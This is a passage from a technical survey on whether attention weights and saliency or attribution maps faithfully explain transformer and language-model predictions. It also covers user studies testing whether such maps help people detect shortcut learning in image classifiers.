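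Recent papers more often test attention on the specific model they use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that attention need not be the only explanation, but also removes the most attended sentences of a legal case to see whether the prediction changes. *CVTA* (2026) applies Serrano and Smith's method to a model that forecasts measurements over time. Setting the weights of the three least attended variables to zero had almost no effect on the error, which the paper counts as evidence that the weights are faithful.

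Such a result may not hold for the same attention mechanism under other conditions. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines a system that detects fake speech. In one of two test conditions, the correlation between attention and the effect of intervening on the model was 0.62 (p = 0.03). In the other it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence that the weights were faithful. The heatmaps were numerically stable in both conditions, so checking their stability would not have revealed the difference.

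## What do attention weights and input attributions show in transformers and large language models?

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute computed one set of attention weights per text. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, compute far more. BERT-base, an early transformer for text, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes a weight from every token to every token. A text of 122 tokens therefore produces more than two million weights. A heatmap over that text shows only 122 numbers, one per token, so it depends on which weights someone picks or how they combine them.

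### Many heads and many layers

An attention head works like the attention layer described earlier, except that every position has its own query and gets its own weighted average. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added to the vector already at each position, which is called a residual connection. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. In an encoder such as BERT, each position can attend to the whole text. Language models that generate text are usually decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

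Averaging attention weights over heads can hide which head affects the prediction. Suppose one head gives "waste" a weight of 0.9 and the full stop 0.1, a second head does the opposite, and only the first head's output affects the logit. The average is 0.5 for each token. Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, which passes a position's own vector to the next layer even if no head attends to it. The weights alone therefore understate how much of its own vector each position keeps.

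After the first layer of a transformer, each position holds a mixture of several tokens, as in an LSTM. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how this affects attention weights in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". The network reads its answer from an extra marker token. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these changes with the marker's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four, and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform.

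### The vectors behind the weights

A head averages transformed vectors, and these can differ greatly in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (x·W_V + b_V)·W_O.

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and W_V, b_V and W_O are learned parameters. A weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a transformed vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. The position with the smaller weight therefore contributes over five times as much. For this reason, Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of αᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ) instead of αᵢⱼ alone.

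They applied this to BERT-base with 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large attention weights to full stops, commas and two kinds of marker, one at the start of the input and one that separates its parts, but these tokens contribute little when measured by the length of the weighted vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, so the large weights fell mostly on short vectors, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This explains Clark and colleagues' otherwise odd finding that changing the weights on the separator does not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words.

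Rarer words also tend to have longer transformed vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. In a German-to-English translation system, the weighted lengths also matched German words to their English translations more accurately than the attention weights did. In one example, the earlier layers attended to the German word for "a", the English word the system had just received as input, while the later layers attended to the German word for "student", the word it was about to produce. Heatmaps of an earlier and a later layer would therefore highlight different German words for the same prediction.

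The weighted length shows how much a position adds to one head's output, but not whether the addition matters to the prediction, because length ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and a long vector has no direct effect on a logit if it is perpendicular to the direction that increases that logit.

### Attention sinks

Decoders also often put large weights on uninformative tokens. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) credit Xiao and colleagues with identifying the "attention sink", the disproportionate share of attention that goes to the first few tokens whatever they mean. Dangal and Shakya also found it in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model. The average weight on a token 95 positions back was 87% lower than on one five positions back, but at exactly 100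 positions back it was 3.7 times as high as at five, because in their samples that position coincided with the start of the text.

One explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to the head. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT uses the separator for this purpose, and Kobayashi and colleagues found short vectors there, which supports this idea. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector can't contain information about later text. A bright first word in a decoder's heatmap therefore gives no information about how the model used the rest of the prompt.

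Sinks also complicate removal tests. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 to three tokens, and the first token's transformed vector is zero. If the software excludes the first token from the attention computation, the other weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the head's output is five times as large. The prediction may change a lot, even though the removed token contributed no content. Attention masking gave more informative results than black patches in the breast MRI study, but in a network with strong sinks it can make a sink token look like evidence for the prediction.

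### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. They average the weights over the heads of each layer, which gives a matrix W, and represent the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I.

They then multiply the matrices of all the layers. Each entry of the product is the sum of the strengths of all paths from an input token to a final position, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

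In a decoder with two tokens and two layers, the first token can attend only to itself, so its weights are (1, 0). Suppose the second token's weights are (0.8, 0.2) in both layers. Averaging the weights with the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection, gives (0.4, 0.6) for the second token and leaves (1, 0) for the first. After two layers, the first token's share at the second position is 0.4·1 + 0.6·0.4 = 0.64, and the second token's share is 0.6·0.6 = 0.36. Without the residual term, the shares would be 0.96 and 0.04.

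After 12 such layers, rollout would attribute only 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, of the second position to the second token, regardless of what either token meant. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias in decoders, where a token can receive attention from later tokens but not from earlier ones, which favors early tokens. They recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying rollout.

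Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that can reach each input token. In the two-token example, the first token can receive 0.4 through each of two routes, or 0.8 in total, and the second can receive 0.6. These scores don't add up to 1, because the method computes each flow separately. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text twice as long needs 16 times as much.

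On the verb task, the last layer's correlation with the effect of replacing each word was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for attention flow and 0.29 for the raw weights. However, the raw weights in the first layer did almost as well as rollout and flow, at 0.69. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the correlations with gradients over 100 examples were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The advantage on the verb task therefore doesn't show that rollout works on other models.

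*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and compared it with its own method, which manipulates attention and observes the effect. On questions about a passage, the average precision was 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for AtMan. Precision is calculated against a marked correct answer, so these scores measure how well the maps locate that answer, not whether they show what the model used. On photographs, rollout produced large artefacts on the last two image patches.

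Rollout assumes that each layer passes on information in proportion to its attention weights, and it leaves out the lengths of the transformed vectors and everything the small networks between attention layers do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not of how the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same map whichever class someone asks about, so it cannot explain why an image classifier chose "husky" over "flute".

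### Adding gradients and relevance

Gradients can make such a map specific to one output. Chefer and colleagues (2021) use a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to assign relevance to every attention weight. They multiply each relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keep the positive products and average them over the heads. Then they add the identity matrix and combine the layers as in rollout. A head that does not affect the class score has a gradient of zero and contributes nothing to the map, which solves the problem with "waste" and the full stop.

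A more recent method, Grad-ELLM, scores the tokens in each layer of a decoder. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, define the score of token i as

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · vᵢ_c),

where λᵢ is the weight on token i, vᵢ_c is entry c of its value vector, and w_c is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to entry c of the attention output. This takes direction into account. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 5), and the gradient is (1, 0). The second token adds the longer vector but gets a score of 0, while the first gets 0.09.

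However, Grad-ELLM calculates λᵢ by rescaling the attention scores from before the softmax so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, instead of using the model's actual attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax would turn into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, become 1, 0.5 and 0. Huang and Chan do this to avoid maps in which one token has nearly all the weight. The map is smoother, but it no longer shows what each token added to the attention output.

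Methods that propagate scores backwards must also either treat the attention weights as constants or account for how they change. Suppose a single attention layer gives two words equal weight. Let sᵢ = θ·vᵢ be what word i would contribute to the logit if it had all the weight, with s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 0. The logit is 0.5·4 + 0.5·0 = 2. With the weights held constant, the first word gets a score of 2 and the second gets 0. But deleting the second word raises the logit from 2 to 4, because the first word then gets all the attention. A word can lower the logit just by taking attention away from other words, and a method that holds the weights constant misses this effect.

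AttnLRP (2024), a version of LRP designed for transformers, divides relevance equally between the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, instead of freezing the weights. It also has its own rule for passing relevance through the softmax. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) classes it with methods that modify gradient times input by changing how backpropagation treats the parts of a transformer. The equal division is a convention, like the straight path in Integrated Gradients. Freezing the weights is also legitimate for measuring what the words contributed given where the model attended, but it is the wrong choice for predicting what would happen if a word were missing.

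### Why a sum of word scores does not fit

For the one-layer model, it is possible to calculate exactly what deleting a word does. Write f for the logit, and assume that the other words keep their attention scores. Then the change is

f − f(without i) = αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) · (sᵢ − f).

In the example, deleting the second word gives 1·(0 − 2) = −2, as before. The attention weight is one factor in this formula, and the other can be positive, negative or zero. A word with a large weight therefore has no effect if its value equals the average of the others. A word can also count against the prediction, which attention weights cannot show because they are never negative. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* found that gradients and LIME can capture such effects.

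The example is also a problem for methods that give each word one number. If the output for an empty text is 0, the Shapley values are 3 and −1, which correctly add up to 2. By these values, the first word alone should give 3, but it gives 4. No pair of numbers matches the model on all the possible deletions. Additivity also fails when a word is repeated. In an additive model, writing "good" twice would count double, but an attention layer without position information averages the two identical vectors and returns the same one.

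Leemann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that common transformer architectures cannot represent the additive models that many attribution methods fit to them. They propose describing each token with two numbers instead, a value and an importance in a softmax. In the two-word example, values of 4 and 0 with equal importance reproduce the output for either word alone and for both together.

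Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can still divide one output among the words. The result is about going further and using the scores as a small model to predict what happens when several words change. A LIME map of a transformer may be useful near the original text but fit badly elsewhere. Checking it on new versions of the text with words deleted would show how badly it fits.

### Changing where a model attends

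Dangal and Shakya tested whether shifting attention changes language models' behavior. They targeted articles, prepositions and punctuation marks because of a hypothesis that these "function tokens" help a model carry context forward. In every layer and head, they added a constant δ to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax. With δ = 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

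The extra attention did not consistently improve performance. Neither GPT-2 nor LLaMA-3.2-1B improved significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what the model has computed at their positions, not because of the attention they receive.

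That conclusion is broader than the evidence. All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, none was trained to follow instructions, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The size of the shift is also puzzling. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by 7.4 before rescaling, so in a single set of weights, a rise of about 20% would mean that function tokens already held around 80% of the attention, leaving little for the intervention to move. The paper's formula for "degradation", the quantity that improves or worsens here, measures attention rather than predictions, so it is unclear how far these percentages describe the models' behaviour.

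A separate experiment measured behaviour. Each text contained four similar facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three, so guessing would succeed in 25% of trials. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. This is the order we would expect if fading attention limits retrieval, because attention faded least in OPT-1.3B, more in LLaMA-3.2-1B and most in GPT-2. Dangal and Shakya say the results run against that idea, because attention fades faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B. Better evidence for their view is that both larger models became more accurate at longer distances, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

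They also inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. They argue that a new comma gives the model an extra position where it can compute something, while the attention experiment only changed the weights on existing positions. But they inserted the random words at random places, so part of the difference may come from placement.

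Other evidence suggests that attention can predict influence if one knows which heads to consult. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat the weight from each head as a separate feature. They delete parts of the context in a set of training examples, record the effect on the generated text, and learn a coefficient for each head that makes the combined weights predict these effects:

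score of token i = Σₕ cₕ · αₕᵢ.

The resulting scores reportedly match methods that require many deletions for each new text, with much less computation. A simple average over heads is less reliable.

The two findings are compatible because a head's weights can indicate which passage a model is using even if adding attention to that passage has no effect. Unlike an ordinary attention heatmap, the learned coefficients relate the weights to the effects of deletion. The coefficients come from particular training examples, so using them for another kind of text requires checking that they still predict those effects.

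### Explaining generated text

A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token from its whole vocabulary and adding it to the input for the next. A saliency map applies to only one of these choices, so an answer of 50 tokens has 50 maps.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe the usual way of combining the attribution maps for individual tokens in an answer. Each map scores all the tokens before the one being explained. The method discards the scores of generated tokens and adds up the scores of the prompt tokens across the maps. This loses any influence that passes through the generated text, for example through an intermediate step in a calculation.

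For example, suppose a prompt states that Tom has three boxes (sentence A) and that each box holds four pens (sentence B). The model first generates a calculation and then the answer. Their maps are:

| Generated text | Sentence A | Sentence B | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The usual method gives A a score of 0.05 and B a score of 0.15 for the answer, which suggests that A hardly mattered. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE (context attribution via graph explanations), also counts influence that passes through the calculation. This raises A's score to 0.05 + 0.80·0.70 = 0.61 and B's to 0.15 + 0.80·0.30 = 0.39.

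To do this for a longer text, CAGE sets negative scores to zero, rescales each map to add up to 1 and collects the maps in a matrix A. The total influence is

Y = A·(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one generated token or sentence, the third is influence through two, and so on. The series is finite because a token can only influence later tokens.

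Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested them on four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, treating each sentence as a unit. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, CAGE covered the necessary sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. In removal tests, it did better in all 80 comparisons they tabulate. Some margins were substantial, such as a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.230 instead of 0.305 on multi-step questions, but others were tiny, such as 0.184 instead of 0.185.

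The removal tests are stronger evidence than the coverage score, which counts a necessary sentence only if its share of the attribution is within 50% of an equal share. The score therefore penalises a map that correctly shows one sentence mattering far more than the others. It also assumes that the model used the sentences a person would need.

Like rollout, CAGE assumes that influence passes on in fixed proportions. Suppose a generated sentence contains a name from sentence A and a date from sentence B, and the answer uses only the date. CAGE still gives A a share of the credit, because its graph records only that the answer depended on the generated sentence. CAGE also discards negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice by noting that negative scores make the totals unstable. They present the graph as a simplified account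 of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

The words a model has already generated also affect its attention maps over images. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, study vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input. In one example, a query about a duck's neck produced a map that highlighted the wing. They attribute this to the earlier generated words, which influence the attention of each later word. Their method takes the map from a word in the prompt rather than a generated word. It then subtracts the average map of the markers before and after the image, since these markers also attend to irrelevant areas. On photographs with labelled object parts, 9.7% of the map's total fell on the correct part, compared with 8.5% for the best earlier method.

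Chen and colleagues call the effect of earlier words on the map contamination, which makes sense if the aim is to locate the neck in the image. But a map meant to explain the answer should change with the earlier words whenever the answer depends on them. A cleaner map from the prompt may show where the model associates "neck" with the image without explaining why it generated a particular word.

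### Comparing maps with the same amount of text removed

Some removal tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives higher scores overall also keeps more words, a problem that the curves for images largely avoid. Huang and Chan found that this distorts the comparison between methods. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and several gradient methods only about 20. Random scores then came second of eight methods when tested on whether the kept words were enough to preserve the prediction.

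Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. If the target is 0.6, a power of 0.5 turns them into 0.9 and 0.3. The words stay in the same order of importance, and every method keeps the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the curve.

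Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five datasets. Random scores now came last on average when the test kept the important words, as they should. When the test removed them, on each model several methods still did no better than random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. They can't tell whether this is because the models need much of the context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top words wrongly.

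The correction makes the comparison fairer, but no method is clearly best. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, had the highest average in the second test on both models. On one model, its lead comes entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, whose scores are several times larger than the rest. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth, behind raw attention, DeepLIFT and a method that sets value vectors to zero. On the other model, its average was 0.520 and the next best was 0.517.

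The study also distinguishes two ways of removing words. In one, the model recomputes its attention without them, so the result includes any shift of attention to the remaining words. In the other, the attention weights stay as they were for the full text. In the earlier two-word example, setting the second word's vector to zero without changing the weights leaves the logit at 2, while excluding the word from the attention computation raises it to 4. Researchers who report a removal test on a transformer should therefore state which version they used.

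### Building attribution into training

Some recent work changes the model so that removing a word becomes a fair test of its importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. In training, a special token replaces randomly chosen words, anywhere from none to all of them, and the model has to reconstruct them. To score a word, the software hides it with the same token and records the drop in the output's logit. The model has seen many texts with hidden words, so the drop shouldn't come from an unfamiliar input.

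Madsen and colleagues argue that attribution methods fail on ordinary models because training doesn't make it meaningful to ask, "What if this word were absent?" They require an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention, and training to have included interventions of that kind. In their own evaluation, the language model Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

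Training with hidden words makes such inputs familiar to the model, but it doesn't solve the problem of evidence that appears twice. It may even worsen it, because the model learns to infer hidden words from their surroundings. If "Paris" is hidden but "the capital of France" appears next to it, the model may infer the name and make the same prediction. The score then measures what "Paris" adds to the rest of the text, but the model may have relied on the word much more than that when it was visible.

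Arora and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and learn the attribution. Their method ranks internal components, such as attention heads and individual neurons, rather than words. At each training step, it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components, and replaces the values of the others with values from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original output. Because k varies, the same ranking has to work for both small and large sets of components.

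They report a score of 5.6 on the leaderboard of a public benchmark for locating such components, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They admit that the benchmark's measure has no upper limit and mostly reflects performance with large sets, so they also test whether small sets preserve the right choice between two outputs. They argue that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply, because their method learns a ranking for a stated purpose, finding the components that matter for a task across many pairs of inputs, instead of scores that must add up to the output. A high-ranking attention head may therefore be important for the task in general, but the ranking doesn't show which words in a given prompt led to a given answer.

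## Do the maps help people predict a model or find its errors?

A saliency map that isn't fully faithful may still help someone check a classifier before deployment, if it draws attention to a flaw that the accuracy figures don't show. Saliency maps have done this for some image classifiers, although it took further experiments to confirm that the flaws were real.

### The source tag on horse photographs

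Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local patches of a photograph in one long vector and applies a linear model to it. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

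The network's map, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's map, computed the same way, highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this when the benchmark was set up.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs and showed that the Fisher vector classifier's output depended on the tag, which the map had highlighted. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag had virtually no effect on the neural network.

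Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces. Changing the input settled that case too, since Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

People can miss a shortcut when they look through maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing that it also used a shortcut. They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups the maps for a class by similarity so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. One group of "aeroplane" maps highlighted the padding that the software had added at the borders to make photographs square. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain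 blue. Padding the photographs differently strongly affected the network's output.

They also examined a network that played the video game Pinball. After long training, its maps no longer highlighted the flippers. Recordings of the games showed that this was because the network was nudging the table to make the ball pass over a scoring switch repeatedly.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

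The first sign of trouble came from testing the networks on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain, not from a map. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on those X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations for the loss. Simpler models did no better, and the loss remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

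They then used saliency maps to find which cues the networks had learned. Their method, Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, here the COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and laterality markers, the printed letters that show which side of the patient is which. The laterality markers differed in style between the two sources.

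DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray and recording the change in the log odds of COVID-19, log(P/(1 − P)). For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

- The negative X-ray's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Judging by the reported p-value, only four of the 1,000 random swaps raised them more.
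- The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. None of the random swaps lowered them as much.

The random patches provide a comparison, since any pasted patch could disturb a network. These figures describe one pair of X-rays, but DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generative networks often added or removed markers and changed the image borders, though they also changed the lungs in medically sensible ways. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class.

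DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the COVID-19 classifiers' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They reason that half of it disappeared at the new hospitals, and that some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work at both the original and new hospitals, such as the patient's sex or position. Their experiments show that networks can recognise sex across hospitals, but not how much the classifiers relied on it. The conclusion is plausible, but they did not directly measure how much of the performance came from signs of disease.

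A later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, also found maps that highlighted annotations, tubes and heart monitor wires. It says only that these highlights "possibly" reflect shortcuts. That caution is appropriate when maps are the only evidence, because gradient maps can highlight sharp edges whether or not a network has learned to use them.

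### When researchers plant the flaw

The horse and X-ray cases are successes that researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how often maps reveal a flaw or suggest one that isn't there. Controlled experiments can measure this, because the researchers build the flaw into the model and know what a correct map should highlight.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in a training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network identified the background correctly in 97% of pictures with no animal. Maps from 15 attribution methods generally gave weight to the background. For 13 of the methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map of the background alone was between 0.44 and 0.70. It was below 0.08 for the other two, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad with squared scores, although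 both had done well when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks after removing pixels.

Maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and compared each mislabelled image's map with the same image's map from a network trained on the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person looking for labelling errors would have seen little difference.

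They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
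| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants mostly rejected the model with wrong labels because they saw that its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predicted breeds to reject a model with a randomised top layer and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. The maps influenced the ratings of the background model more. Most participants said its maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended it.

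Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the model's predictions. They accept that this may be because the participants knew something about dogs, and that people might behave differently in a task where they can't judge the answers themselves. All three groups they compare saw maps, so the ratings don't show how well people would have done without any.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

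A person who already suspects that a model relies on the hospital's tag can check whether the map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the user has no such suspicion. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a cue in the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

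They then compared maps from networks that relied on the tag with maps from networks that did not. All the test images in this comparison contained the tag. The figures are the average similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Images and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, network uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
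| Hands, network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, network uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more clearly for the network that ignored it. Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm with their watermark. A highlighted tag is a reason to test whether the network uses the tag, but it doesn't indicate that the network does.

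If the user's images don't contain the tag, no map can highlight it. The maps of the two kinds of network did differ on such images. For hands, their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, except with guided backpropagation, where it was 0.75. But someone with a single network has no second map to compare, and a difference between maps wouldn't identify the missing tag. None of the methods revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Blur is spread over a large area, and some real shortcuts are also not confined to one place. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

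Their user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. They rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier, again from 1 to 5, with one of four kinds of help:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
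| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. Participants rejected the flawed model only when they used TCAV and had been told about shortcuts. Because users must name the concept in advance, TCAV is more useful for testing a suspected problem than for discovering a new one.

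Participants who had not been told about shortcuts gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 with maps and 4 without, so the maps had some effect. Adebayo and colleagues call the maps ineffective because a median of 3 is not a rejection. That judgment is fair if the user has to decide whether to release the model, but a rating of 3 might be enough to make a cautious team investigate further.

### The method has to fit the shortcut

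The medical imaging tutorial *When Explanations Lie: Stress-Testing Saliency Maps Before Clinical Deployment* (not the paper by Sixt and colleagues with the same main title) shows how much the choice of method can matter. It adds a bright square to one corner of children's chest X-rays that show pneumonia and to the opposite corner of those that don't. A network trained on these images is right on 100% of test images with the square and 67% without it. About 63% of the test images show pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would do nearly as well on the unmarked images.

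For one marked image, the share of each map's total score that fell on the square was:

- almost 100% for occlusion
- 57% for Integrated Gradients
- 27% for SmoothGrad
- 26% for the plain gradient
- 2% for Grad-CAM.

The square covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM barely singled it out. The tutorial attributes this to Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Occlusion had an advantage because its hiding patch was exactly the size of the square. Replacing the square with grey lowered the network's predicted probability of pneumonia from 1.0 to 0.40, confirming that the network depended on it. A user who had looked only at the Grad-CAM map would have had no reason to test the square.

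Attention weights can also fail to highlight a planted cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in those labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only the articles could predict the label, and the model was over 97% accurate. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, so a reader of the heatmap would hardly have noticed them.

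### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

Other studies test whether people who see maps can predict what a model will do or recognise when it is wrong. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested representative attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. The methods helped people understand the model much more in some scenarios than in others. This is a reason not to give a single verdict on whether maps are useful, or to choose a method because it did well in someone else's task.

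According to Adebayo and colleagues (2020), Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output for new images.

The result also depends on what the maps are compared with. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, compared maps with the training images most similar to the one being classified. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) summarize the result as showing that the maps were no more effective than these images. This comparison doesn't show whether maps are better than no explanation, but it is more useful to a designer choosing what to display.

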